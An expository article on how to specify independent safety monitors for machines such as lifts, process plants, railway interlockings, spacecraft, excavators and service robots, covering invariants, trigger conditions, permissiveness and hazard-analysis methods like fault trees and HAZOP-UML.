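# Specifying what a safety monitor must check in automatic and autonomous systems

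## What a safety monitor is and what its specification must state

A safety monitor is a mechanism, separate from a machine's main controller, that observes the machine and its surroundings and intervenes to keep it out of harmful states. Railways and process plants have used such mechanisms for decades, and engineers now build them into mobile robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2011) lists safety manager, checker, guardian agent and safety bag as names for much the same device.

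Most controlled machines work in a loop. Sensors measure something, the main controller computes the next command from the measurements, and actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry it out. The monitor is separate from this loop. It has its own sensors, or at least its own access to the readings, and it can override the controller by applying a brake, blocking a command on its way to the motors, or cutting the power. It takes no part in the machine's actual work. For example, a delivery robot's controller plans a route and steers along it, while the monitor may check only the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.

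A safety monitor's specification must state what the monitor checks and what it does when a check fails. Much of the difficulty of monitoring lies in getting this specification right.

### Why engineers can trust a simple monitor

Nobody can fully verify the controller of a complex robot. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, explains the limits of the usual techniques. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach, but there can be too many states to search, and engineers often have no accurate model of the robot. Field tests are expensive, can be dangerous, and cover only the situations the testers had time for. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* (2014) starts from the premise that fault-free software is hardly attainable for such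 machines, so designers should assume that faults remain and add a separate channel that keeps them from hurting anyone.

Rushby (2008) points out in *Runtime Certification* that certifiers have traditionally asked to see the software in its final form, with all the evidence for it, but developers now often settle the final configuration only when they integrate, load or even run the system. Certifiers can still, at least in principle, examine all of a small monitor with fixed rules.

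The monitor avoids most of these difficulties because it does so little. The simplest designs compare a few sensor values with thresholds, and an engineer can test or prove the behaviour of such a program far more thoroughly than that of a route planner. If the monitor is also independent of the controller, with separate hardware and sensors, an error in the controller cannot spread to it.

In practice, a monitor may be only partly independent of the controller. Masson mentions a robot whose monitor could filter commands or stop the machine but shared the controller's perception of its surroundings. If the controller of such a robot overestimates the distance to a wall by a metre, the monitor does too, and the check passes. Simplicity also limits an independent monitor. According to Masson, it has less information and fewer ways to intervene than monitoring built into the control software,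 which can detect more and recover more gracefully. She accepts these limits because the independent monitor is the last barrier and has to work when everything else has failed.

Even a monitor that engineers have proved to follow its rules can fail to protect people if those rules are wrong, so much of the burden of ensuring safety moves from the controller's code to the monitor's specification.

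### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

How hard the rules are to write depends on the kind of machine. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds.

An *automatic* system carries out prescribed activities. It may have options, but its designers have generally fixed them in advance, and they follow a rigid cycle. In a lift, for example, passengers choose the floor, but every journey consists of the same few steps.

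An *adaptive* system adjusts its performance using feedback from its environment, usually through tight continuous control. Cruise control does this when it opens the throttle on a hill. If the same situation recurs, an adaptive system responds in the same way, perhaps more efficiently.

An *autonomous* system, such as a driverless car, makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Its behavior depends on its assessment of its own situation as well as on the environment. For instance, it may stop responding to sensors it has assessed as inaccurate, or respond differently to a situation it has met several times before.

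Real machines combine automatic and autonomous behavior. Masson's main case is a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. Much of its mission is scripted: drive to the runway, follow one line of lamps, turn, follow the other line, and return to base. But the robot computes its own path from a map. Its operator supervises with a tablet from the end of the runway, far from the robot and unable to see it. Fisher and colleagues note that people and machines commonly share the decisions, and that at higher levels of autonomy there will probably be no operator able to step in quickly. When no operator can step in, the monitor has to do what an attentive one would have done.

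The system's surroundings are the first thing that changes for the person who writes the rules. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that stays the same over the system's life. This assumption is reasonable for a lift shaft but not for a shopping centre. Masson recounts that in 2016 a security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground and drove into the child. The following year, a robot of the same model patrolling office buildings in Washington went down a flight of stairs and into a fountain. A rule such as "stop when a person is ahead" could have helped the toddler only if the robot's sensors could also detect a person lying down.

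The right safety rule may also differ from one task to the next. A speed that is harmless while a robot crosses an empty hall is dangerous while it hands someone a tool. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues give this as a reason why rules for autonomous systems become complex. *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes* deals with this by dividing a robot's operation into modes according to its tasks, and *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* makes the rules depend on both the vehicle's operating mode and the situation around it.

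The autonomous machine also lacks a fixed sequence of operations, so there is no complete script to compare its behaviour with. The rules for a guarded press, by contrast, can list the whole cycle (guard closes, press descends, press rises, guard opens) and treat any other order as a fault. Masson distinguishes two traditions of monitoring that roughly match this difference. One checks the order and timing of events. The other, which she follows, checks the current values of variables and acts to keep them inside a safe envelope, regardless of the events that led to them.

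*The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. That seems right for a monitor's specification. The specification must state the same items for a lift as for a runway robot, although how hard they are to fill in differs.

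### What a complete specification states

The central part of the specification is the *safety invariant*, a condition that must always hold for the system to be safe. In Masson's example, the invariant is that a robot's speed stays below a maximum. A state that violates the invariant is a *catastrophic state*. She treats such states as irreversible, since braking after an injury doesn't undo it. The monitor must therefore act while the invariant still holds.

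This is the purpose of *warning states*, which are still safe but lie close enough to the catastrophic states that the monitor must act in them. Masson defines them so that every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one passes through at least one warning state. For the speed limit, the warning states are all speeds between some lower threshold and the maximum. The gap between that threshold and the maximum is the *safety margin*, and its size depends on the machine's dynamics and on how long the monitor takes to detect and react.

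The *trigger condition* is the observable condition that makes the monitor start to act, and an *intervention* is an action the monitor can impose. Some interventions, such as braking, move the system back towards a safe state. Others, which Masson calls interlocks, only prevent a change, for example by keeping an arm from extending. A trigger condition and its intervention form a *safety rule*, and the rules that together protect one invariant form a *strategy*.

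A lift door is enough to show all the items together. Suppose that the door closes at 0.25 metres per second and that a sensor on its leading edge picks up anything within 10 centimetres. (The figures are invented.)

| Item | What the author must state | Lift door |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The condition that must always hold | The closing door never touches a person |
| Observable variables | What the monitor can measure | Distance from the door's edge to the nearest object; direction of the door's motion |
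| Trigger condition | When the monitor acts | The door is closing and an object is within 10 cm |
| Intervention | What it does | Stop the door and reopen it |
| Timing | How quickly the intervention must take effect | The door must stop within 0.4 seconds of the trigger |
| Release | When normal operation may resume | The doorway has been clear for 2 seconds |

The invariant is about a person, but the sensor can detect only an object, so the specification uses the presence of an object as a substitute. This errs on the safe side, because the door also reopens for a suitcase. In the case of the toddler and the security robot, the substitution erred on the unsafe side.

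The timing entry is the 10-centimetre distance divided by the door's speed of 0.25 metres per second, which gives 0.4 seconds. That assumes the person stands still. If someone thrusts a hand towards the edge at 1 metre per second, the gap closes at 1.25 metres per second and the monitor has only 0.08 seconds. Filling in one line of the table can easily mean revising another. If no motor can respond that quickly, for example, the author has to change the sensor, the door's speed or the invariant itself, perhaps from "no contact" to "no contact above a certain force".

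Release is the easiest item to forget. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* notes that existing monitors consider only a very limited set of interventions, such as an irreversible power cut, for which the question of release hardly arises. A lift door that reopened and stayed open permanently would never touch anyone again, but the lift would be useless. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems* makes the same point about a vehicle with its emergency brakes permanently on.

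*Permissiveness* is the degree to which a monitor lets the system reach the states it needs for its work. Masson gives two versions of the requirement. *Universal permissiveness* requires that every non-catastrophic state remain reachable from every other, so the monitor may close some paths between two states but not all of them. *Simple permissiveness* requires only that every non-catastrophic state be reachable from the starting state. An emergency stop that nobody can reverse satisfies simple permissiveness, because the robot could have reached the other states before the stop, but it violates universal permissiveness. A release condition allows a monitor to stop a machine and still satisfy universal permissiveness.

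### Safety properties and liveness properties

A monitor can check only some of the requirements an engineer might place on a machine. The relevant distinction, drawn by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977, is between *safety properties* ("nothing bad happens") and *liveness properties* ("something good eventually happens"). For example, "the door never closes on a person" is a safety property, and "the door eventually closes" is a liveness property.

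The formal definitions, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider completed in the 1980s, explain why the difference matters to a monitor. In these definitions, a property is the set of executions it allows, and an execution is an endless sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the door has hit someone, for instance, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. For example, a door that has stood open for an hour may still close in the next minute.

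A monitor has only a finite *trace*, the sequence of states or events up to now. A violation of a safety property appears at a definite point in such a trace, but a violation of a liveness property never does, because what the property requires could still happen later. Some requirements combine both kinds of property, and a monitor can detect violations of only the safety part.

The technical term "safety property" does not quite match the everyday meaning of safety. "A passenger trapped in the lift is eventually let out" matters a great deal to the passenger, but it is a liveness property, so no monitor could ever report a breach. Adding a deadline fixes this. "A trapped passenger is let out within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can tell from the trace that a passenger is still trapped after 30 minutes. Anyone writing monitor rules should therefore question the word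 "eventually" and ask for a specific time limit instead.

The monitor cannot check permissiveness either, for a different reason. Permissiveness concerns what the system could still do, and a trace records only what the system did. For example, a robot that stood still all morning may have been free to move the whole time. Masson therefore checks permissiveness on a model of the system before the monitor is installed.

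### The question of explicit methods

A list of what a specification contains does not show how to arrive at those contents. *Independent Safety Systems for Autonomy*, a 2007 report from LAAS-CNRS and the space company Astrium, addresses this problem. According to its abstract, it surveys the state of the art in safety monitoring to present the explicit methods for specifying a safety system's behaviour. It also studies how such systems are designed and what they can monitor.

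An *explicit specification* is a written statement of what the monitor checks and does, produced by a stated method, that other people can review. Every working monitor is specified in a looser sense, because somebody determined its behaviour, even if only by choosing a threshold while writing the code. With an explicit specification, a reviewer can ask why the lift's sensor reaches 10 centimetres and not 20, and get an answer other than the programmer's judgement.

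Later work suggests that the question stayed open. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues wrote in 2011 that many monitors existed but few methods for determining their rules. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) still described the specification of safety rules as "hardly explored so far", and LAAS-CNRS calls the usual practice for autonomous systems "typically ad hoc". These three assessments are not independent, because they all come from LAAS-CNRS, which was developing its own method to fill the gap. They also concern robots and other autonomous systems, so they provide little evidence about older automatic ones.

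## Interlocks, safety bags and the first monitors for robots

Process plants, machine shops and railways each developed explicit ways to specify a monitor long before robots were used outside the laboratory. The first people to put monitors on robots borrowed from these methods.

### Specifying a trip in a process plant

In a chemical plant, the main controller continuously regulates the pressure in a reactor. The monitor does nothing until the pressure climbs too high, then shuts the reactor down. Engineers call this shutdown a *trip*. IEC 61511, the international standard for these shutdown systems in the process industries, requires a document called the safety requirements specification before detailed design begins.

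The document specifies each protective function separately. For an overpressure trip, the author states the measurement, the value at which the trip acts, the valves that must move, how quickly they must move, the safe state they should produce and how operators reset the system afterwards. This list is close to the one for the lift door, but the standard adds several requirements because the monitor itself can fail. The author must estimate how often the plant will need the trip and specify what fraction of those demands it may miss, how often it must be tested, what happens when a sensor loses power, how many false trips are allowed and how the function may be bypassed during maintenance.

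In an invented example, a steam-heated reactor can withstand 12 bar, and its pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second with the feed and steam valves wide open. If the sensors and logic take 1 second to respond and the valves take 4 seconds to close, the pressure can rise by another 1 bar after it reaches the trip point. Setting the trip point at 10 bar therefore keeps the peak to about 11 bar.

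Engineers commonly record such functions in a *cause-and-effect matrix*. Each row is a trigger condition, each column is an intervention, and a cross means that the condition triggers the intervention.

| Cause | Close feed valve | Close steam valve | Open vent valve | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at or above 10 bar | X | X | X | X |
| Temperature at or above 180 °C | | X | | X |
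| Operator presses the emergency button | X | X | | X |

Each row lists everything that happens after one cause, and each column lists everything that can move one valve, so a technician can use the steam valve's column to look for the reason it closed. A reviewer should also question the blank cells. In this matrix, for example, high temperature doesn't close the feed valve. Leaving it open helps if the feed is cold and dilutes the mixture, but the blank is a mistake if the feed is what reacts and gives off the heat.

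The causes listed in the matrix have to come from a hazard analysis. Whoever fills it in must decide on every listed pair of cause and effect, and a programmer can then turn the matrix into logic almost mechanically and test each cross. If nobody thought of a blocked outlet, the matrix will lack that row and still look complete.

The matrix also handles order and context badly. "Close the steam valve, wait ten seconds, then open the vent" needs a note beside it, as does a low-flow trip that must stay off during start-up. Two crosses in one column mean that either cause is enough, so if an intervention requires several causes together, that combination needs its own row. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. A plant rarely needs rows for many of them, because closing the feed is the right response in nearly all cases. But a self-driving vehicle may need to brake for an obstacle,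 brake less hard if a lorry is close behind, and steer if the road is icy, so its matrix soon becomes too large to review.

### Two-out-of-three voting

The row "pressure at or above 10 bar" does not specify what should happen when a pressure sensor is wrong. A common solution is to fit three sensors and trip when at least two indicate high pressure.

Let each channel fail to respond on 1% of demands, and let the failures be independent. The vote fails if exactly two channels fail or if all three do. With p = 0.01, the probability is

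3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03% of demands. One sensor alone would miss 1%. Two sensors, either of which could trip the plant, would do better still and miss only 0.01%, but then every false reading from either sensor would stop production. The two-out-of-three vote ignores any single false reading, which is why plants accept the slightly worse figure.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the channels fail independently, which is seldom quite true. Sludge may block the pipes connecting all three sensors to the reactor, or one technician may have calibrated all three wrongly. Suppose that 5% of a channel's failures are *common-cause failures*, which disable all three channels together. These failures would disable the system on 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, of demands. Independent failures would add about 0.027%, for a total of about 0.077%, so common causes would account for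 nearly two-thirds of the total.

Adding a fourth identical sensor, with two votes still enough to trip the plant, would nearly eliminate the independent part but leave the common 0.05% unchanged. Better sensors that halved each channel's failure rate would cut the independent part to a quarter but the common part only to a half. It makes more sense to address the shared cause, for example by using a sensor of a different type with its own connection to the vessel. The valves need the same scrutiny, because if the only feed valve sticks open on 1% of demands, the feed will continue on those demands even when the sensors vote correctly.

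The 5% share is estimated from past failures, on the assumption that the plant stays much as it was. *Rethinking Independence in Safety Systems* argues that independence used to depend on isolated systems, mechanical sensors and failures that were random and sporadic, and that connected networks, outsourced services and cyberattacks now undermine it. An attacker who can change the trip value in one networked sensor can probably change it in all three.

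On a mobile robot, the share of common-cause failures may be much larger from the start. Low sun can blind three cameras at once, and three copies of a program will make the same error on the same picture.

### Placing a light curtain

A press or a cutting machine often has a *light curtain* in front of it, a row of light beams that stops the machine when a hand interrupts one of them. If the curtain stands too close, the hand arrives before the blade has stopped. ISO 13855, a standard on the positioning of safeguards, gives the minimum separation distance in its 2010 edition as

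S = K × T + C.

K is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the machine has stopped, including the curtain's response time. C is an allowance for how far a finger or hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that faces the approaching person and can detect objects of d millimetres, where d is at most 40, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres.

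For a 30 mm curtain, C is 8 × 16, or 128 mm. If the stopping time is 0.25 seconds, the first calculation, with K at 2,000 mm per second (the speed of a reaching hand), gives 500 + 128 = 628 mm. The standard permits a second calculation when the first result exceeds 500 mm, because someone that far from the machine has to step forward as well as reach. This one sets K at 1,600 mm per second, which is closer to walking speed, and gives 400 + 128 = 528 mm. If the second result had been below 500 mm, the designer would have had to use 500 mm. ISO revised the standard in 2024, so anyone who installs a real curtain should take the formula and constants from that edition.

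Unlike the cause-and-effect matrix, this method produces a number that the specification needs. The designer enters a measured stopping time and the curtain's resolution, and the formula gives the required safety distance. The guarantee holds only while those inputs remain accurate. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time to 0.35 seconds, the required distance grows to 688 mm, and a curtain left at 528 mm is 160 mm too close.

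The formula also assumes that the dangerous part stays in one place and the person approaches it. A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, and the robot's stopping time changes with its speed, load and the floor.

### Elektra's safety bag

A railway *interlocking* prevents a signaller from setting up a collision. It lets a signal clear only when the points on the route are set correctly, the track ahead is free and no conflicting route is in use. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking, Elektra, in 1985 and gave it two channels of different design.

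The main channel works out which points to move and which signals to clear. The other channel, the *safety bag*, checks each command against a set of rules before it can take effect. An early prototype of the safety bag had roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions written as *production rules*, which pair conditions with a conclusion. A typical rule might require the safety bag to reject a command to clear the signal for a route if any points on that route are not locked in position.

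These rules came from signalling regulations that railways had built up over more than a century, often after accidents, so the main task was to transcribe them correctly. The notation helps because a signalling engineer can read the rules one at a time and compare them with the regulations. The rules also refer to simple states. Points lie left, right or somewhere in between, and a section of track is either occupied or free, so the safety bag can hold a nearly complete description of the station.

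Elektra uses redundancy in two ways. Kantz and Koza explain that the differently designed channels provide safety, while active triplication, in which three computers run in parallel, provides availability and reliability. Triplication handles a computer that breaks, but it can't catch a programming error, because all three copies make the same error, just as one calibration mistake makes three pressure sensors all read wrong. The safety bag can catch such an error, unless the developers of the two channels both misread the same regulation.

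Voting terms such as "two out of two" can mislead readers because their meaning varies between industries. *Field Element Controller Platform for Safety Related Railways Applications* (Romera and Parro, 2003) describes an Alcatel controller for trackside equipment that runs in either two-out-of-two or two-out-of-three mode and suits the highest safety level in both. On a railway, "two out of two" means that both computers must agree before anything moves, so a disagreement stops the trains. In a process plant, it usually means that both sensors must agree before the plant trips, so one dead sensor disables the protection. Specification writers should therefore state what action the votes authorise.

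Elektra later controlled large installations. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports its delivery to the marshalling yard at Wels, which has 188 sets of points. Alcatel called the Wels system the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria.

### Supervising a spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers adopted both the idea and the name "safety bag". In *Software Safety Supervision On-board Autonomous Spacecraft* (2004), Blanquart and colleagues describe two generic components they developed and tried out. One is an on-board safety bag that monitors a set of safety properties. The other is a "plausibility checker" that examines procedures on the ground before controllers upload them to the spacecraft.

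A checker on the ground and an on-board monitor can catch different problems. Suppose a procedure opens a fuel valve in its third step and never closes it. The ground checker can find this error by reading ahead, while an on-board monitor of current values might detect it only when the tank runs low. But the ground checker cannot predict that a heater will fail an hour before the procedure runs.

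A check on the ground works as long as people there write the procedures, but a more autonomous satellite has to check on board whether a sequence of instructions is safe to execute. Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, propose a "telecommand verifier" that does this, developed from a model of the satellite's functional behaviour. Its rules depend on that model, so an error in the model could let a dangerous sequence through.

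Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) describe a software agent that had run on NASA's EO-1 spacecraft since 2003, choosing new targets when it detected scientifically interesting events. They surrounded the agent with several layers of redundant safeguards, which first try to prevent anomalies and then detect and respond to any that occur.

For much of its life, a satellite with a fault has a reasonable safe state in which it turns its solar panels towards the sun, switches off whatever it doesn't need and waits for instructions. This does not work in every phase of a mission. Blanquart (2011) lists launchers, rendezvous and re-entry as cases that need continuity of service. A capsule can't stop during re-entry, so a monitor that detects a fault then has to keep the craft flying, perhaps by switching to a backup computer.

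### The Lancaster excavator

The LUCIE project at Lancaster University applied the independent monitor to a heavy machine, a robot excavator that works on the same site as people. *LUCIE the Robot Excavator* (Seward, Margrave and colleagues, 1996) describes a converted tracked mini-excavator that digs trenches by itself and adapts to the soil. For instance, if the ground is too hard for the commanded movement, it tries a shallower cut.

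They faced a conflict that a British report on advanced robots had identified in 1992. A robot needs flexible, AI-type software to deal with a changing world, but requiring formal methods throughout would in effect rule that software out. They therefore used a separate *safety manager* on its own processor. It monitors the surroundings, and any behaviour that could be dangerous needs its permission. It doesn't check how the digging software reached its decision.

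The sensors available to it included a tilt sensor, bump sensors and a scanning laser. Seward and colleagues acknowledge that the laser scans a nearly flat plane, so it misses anything entirely above or below that plane. It also reports only the closest object, so the excavator's own boom can hide a person standing behind it. They planned to mount the laser on top of the cab, where the boom would usually not block it.

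LUCIE also shows why the light-curtain calculation doesn't transfer directly. Its cab can turn at up to 1.5 radians per second, so a bucket 4 metres from the axis (an assumed distance) would move sideways at up to 6 metres per second. That is nearly four times the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second that ISO 13855 assumes. The laser completes ten sweeps per second, so the bucket can travel 60 centimetres between sweeps.

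Seward and colleagues also describe how to derive the safety requirements. The analysis starts from five documents, which describe the machine's physical characteristics, its mission, its environment, the safety criteria and the regulations. In one example environment, a fence keeps the public off the site, but no barrier separates the machine from the workers. The criteria include causing no more accidents than a similar manual excavator and being available for 75% of a 24-hour day. The availability requirement rules out a safety manager that blocks everything. A software tool then supports the hazard analysis, using fault trees to compute the probability that each hazard leads to an incident.

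The group had already applied HAZOP, a structured search for deviations, to the excavator's sequence of operations in *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation* (Zhang, Bradley and Seward, 1993). In *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (2000), Seward, Pace and colleagues used a hazard analysis to define the machine's safety requirements, and found that an early design and an unstructured site raised problems for existing analysis methods. LUCIE's requirements were therefore based on a method, but the 1996 paper gives no procedure for turning a hazard into a trigger condition. The digging software has about seventy production rules, but the paper gives no notation for the safety manager's rules.

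Later work at Lancaster moved safety into the planning software. *An Approach to Safety for a Robotic Excavator* (Pace and Seward, 2000) handles safety at several levels of the control system. *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments* (Seward, Pace and Agate, 2007) lets the robot weigh safety against progress on its task, and in simulation changing the weights makes the same robot take more or less risk. This may well produce better driving, but it is much harder to review than a rule that forbids slewing near a person, because a weight on risk does not forbid any particular action. The planner would still need an independent monitor with fixed rules beneath it.

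Other excavator builders stayed closer to the practice used for guarded machines. *Obstacle detection and safeguarding for a high-speed autonomous hydraulic excavator* (Leger, Rowe and Bares, 1998) combines obstacle detection, which prevents collisions, with motion detection, which halts the excavator when an unexpected person or vehicle approaches. EU-OSHA, the European workplace-safety agency, describes a robotic trench digger whose operators can set up geofences, digital safety barriers and emergency stops around it. These measures restore the fence around the site, partly in software, and make the robot's surroundings more like those of a press.

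### The guardian agent

The guardian agent of John Fox and Subrata Das came from medicine. They described it in *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book on artificial intelligence in hazardous applications. The agent checks proposed actions, such as the next step in a course of chemotherapy.

Its rules use a logic that can express which actions are safe, permitted or obligatory. For example, if a necessary treatment has a dangerous side effect and another drug reduces that effect, a rule might require the plan to include the other drug. Researchers derived the rules by reading existing cancer-treatment protocols and extracting the safety principles that recurred in them.

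That is a different source from the railway's regulations and Lancaster's hazard analysis, and its advantage is that a principle about side effects also applies to drugs invented after it was written. But the agent can apply the principle only if its medical knowledge includes the side effect in question. The check misses any effect that is not in the database, much as a cause-and-effect matrix misses any hazard that has no row.

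### Checking requests inside a robot

Researchers at LAAS-CNRS placed the monitor between a robot's planning software and the software that drives its hardware. Their robots have three layers of control. A decisional layer makes plans, an executive layer breaks the plans into steps, and a functional layer operates the wheels, cameras and other devices. The upper layers send *requests* to the functional layer, such as to drive to given coordinates.

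Py and Ingrand (2004), in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, added a component that acts as a safety bag for this traffic, allowing acceptable states and preventing forbidden ones. Engineers write a model of the acceptable and dangerous states, then use model-checking techniques to synthesise the component from it. The result resembles an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. No question appears twice on any path through the chart, so the checking time has an upper limit. Engineers can also verify properties of the chart before the robot runs. In trials on their own mobile robots, Py and Ingrand found that the component could catch errors by the decisional software that would otherwise have been disastrous.

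Powell, Arlat and colleagues give examples of what such a layer must enforce in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*. A robot with an arm should not drive fast while the arm is extended, and a satellite should not fire its thrusters unless a cover protects its camera lens. They distinguish five types of property. In the table, x and y are activities, and the rover examples are invented.

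| Property | Requirement | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | x may start only if a stated condition holds | Reject x, or make the condition true first | Drive only if the arm is folded |
| Excluded start | x may start only if y is not running | Reject x | No panorama may begin while the rover drives |
| Excluded execution | x may run only in the absence of requests for y | Interrupt x | A request to drive cuts a panorama short |
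| Exclusion | Both of the two preceding requirements | Reject or interrupt x | Driving always takes priority over panoramas |
| Mutual exclusion | x and y never run together | Reject the newer request or interrupt the older activity | Driving and drilling never overlap |

The robot could also queue a request until the conflict has passed, but Powell and colleagues do not consider this viable in practice because of the possible delays. Whoever writes a mutual exclusion rule has to choose whether the robot rejects the newer request or interrupts the older activity. Rejecting the newer request protects work in progress, which is sensible for a drill that might jam if it stopped halfway. If the newer request is to retreat from a cliff edge, the robot should interrupt the older activity.

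These properties are interlocks in the railway sense. "Drive only if the arm is folded" has the same form as "clear the signal only if the points are locked". Interlocks work here because the planner has to choose its requests from a list that the designers fixed, even though it may combine them in ways nobody foresaw. At this one interface, an autonomous robot is much like an automatic system, and engineers can check the list pair by pair for activities that conflict.

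Engineers must still decide which states are dangerous, and the synthesized checker will miss any that they leave out of their model. The list of requests also covers only those made within the robot, so it omits external events, such as a child running in front of the rover.

### Hazard lists and safe states

Rules for the automatic systems were easier to write for two reasons. Their designers, like those of a lift, could list the hazards in advance because rails and fences keep the surroundings under control. They could also rely on one safe state for most hazards. Stopping the trains, shutting off the feed or halting the blade removes the danger whatever caused it, so the designers had to work out when to intervene but rarely how. A failure of the monitor can also lead to the safe state. For example, a spring closes the valve when the air supply fails, and a signal without power holds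 the trains.

There are exceptions. A reactor that produces its own heat needs its cooling pump to keep running, and a burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops. But these exceptions are few enough that engineers can find them and write special rules for them.

A robot working among people has less of both advantages. Seward, Pace and Agate argue that advanced mobile robots in changing surroundings probably cannot rely on isolation or on limits to their motion, because such restrictions would prevent too much useful work. *Hybrid Safety Framework for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025) finds that established standards for road vehicles and earth-moving machinery do not fully address AI-driven perception and decisions in unstructured environments.

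Stopping is also less dependable for robots. Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025), in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, write that simple mechanisms such as emergency braking are not enough on their own for robots in public space. A delivery robot that brakes on a tram line to avoid one collision risks being hit by a tram, and a robot arm that freezes while pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing.

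Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues worked on a robot that helps elderly people walk, stand up and sit down. If it cuts power to its motors while someone is halfway out of a chair, that person may lose their support and fall. If it carries on, it may pull them over. The right intervention depends on what the person is doing, so the trigger condition has to include the person's activity, and the robot needs a sensor to detect it.

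## From hazard analysis to the conditions a monitor checks

Every rule for the walking-aid robot must be reduced to a condition that a small program can test several times a second. "The patient must not fall" is not such a condition, because by the time a sensor detects a fall it is too late to act. To derive a testable condition, engineers identify the hazard, state an invariant that excludes it, keep only the variables the monitor can observe, set the safety margin and then write the trigger condition. Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues worked through such a sequence for this robot in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne* and arrived at more than thirty safety rules.

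Several kinds of analysis can identify the hazards, such as fault trees, HAZOP-UML and STPA. Each gives the person writing the rules a different starting point.

### Fault trees

A fault tree traces one unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, puts its immediate causes underneath and repeats this for each cause until the remaining events, such as a valve sticking, need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together.

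For the steam-heated reactor that can withstand 12 bar, two lines of an invented tree might read:

- The vessel bursts if the pressure exceeds 12 bar AND the relief valve fails to open.
- The pressure exceeds 12 bar if the steam valve sticks open OR the outlet clogs OR the controller's pressure sensor reads low.

All the causes in the second line act through high pressure, so one trigger condition on pressure covers them. It would also cover a cause the analyst forgot. The listed causes still matter for the rest of the specification. The trip needs its own sensor because the controller's sensor may read low, and it needs a second valve to close because the steam valve may stick.

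A fault tree requires a fairly settled design. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, lists it among the methods for later stages of development, which focus more on reliability. If the tree is complete and the failure rates are accurate, it shows which combinations of failures cause a given dangerous event and how probable they are. The method suits a plant or an interlocking, where most dangerous events begin with a component failure.

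An autonomous robot can also cause harm while every component works, because its planner chose a bad route. An analyst can add that choice to the fault tree, but nobody has a failure rate for it or a list of basic events to put under it. Guiochet says quantitative risk analysis has limited use for such robots because users are present and the decision software is non-deterministic.

### HAZOP-UML

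HAZOP originated in the process industries in the 1970s. A team combines each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For example, "more" with "temperature" gives "temperature too high", and the team then discusses what could cause that and what would follow.

A robot that helps someone out of a chair has no such obvious list of parameters. Guiochet's method takes the parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for designing software and systems. A *use case* describes one service the robot provides, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A *sequence diagram* shows, in order, the messages and physical contacts between the person and the robot.

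In the walking aid's use case for standing up, one precondition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this precondition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. This causes excessive effort and possibly a fall. A monitor could therefore block the standing-up movement unless the patient's measured distance and direction are within set limits. The use case has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, so this one service has 54 possible deviations.

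Some lines of the analysis give the monitor's condition almost directly. For instance, one recommendation is that the walking aid regularly send a signal to the medical staff's control panel, and that an alarm sound if the signal stops. The observable variable is the time since the last signal, and whoever writes the rule only has to choose the limit.

Guiochet reports that one analyst needed less than half a month for each of three robots. On the walking aid, the analysis found every hazard that a workshop of safety and robotics experts had found, and some that they had missed, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an intervention. This shows that HAZOP-UML can find more than a preliminary workshop does, but the result concerns one robot and comes from the laboratory that developed the method. Guiochet writes that no single technique can find every hazard.

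The counts from the three projects, and those Masson gives for the Sterela runway robot, show how much depends on the analyst. A deviation is "interpreted" if the analyst could give it a concrete meaning. The totals combine use cases and sequence diagrams.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Share interpreted | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS project) | 1,694 | 768 | 45% | 21 |
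| Factory robot with an arm (SAPHARI project) | 2,520 | 152 | 6% | 28 |
| Walking aid (MIRAS project) | 993 | 297 | 30% | 16 |
| Sterela runway robot | 1,623 | 226 | 14% | 10 |

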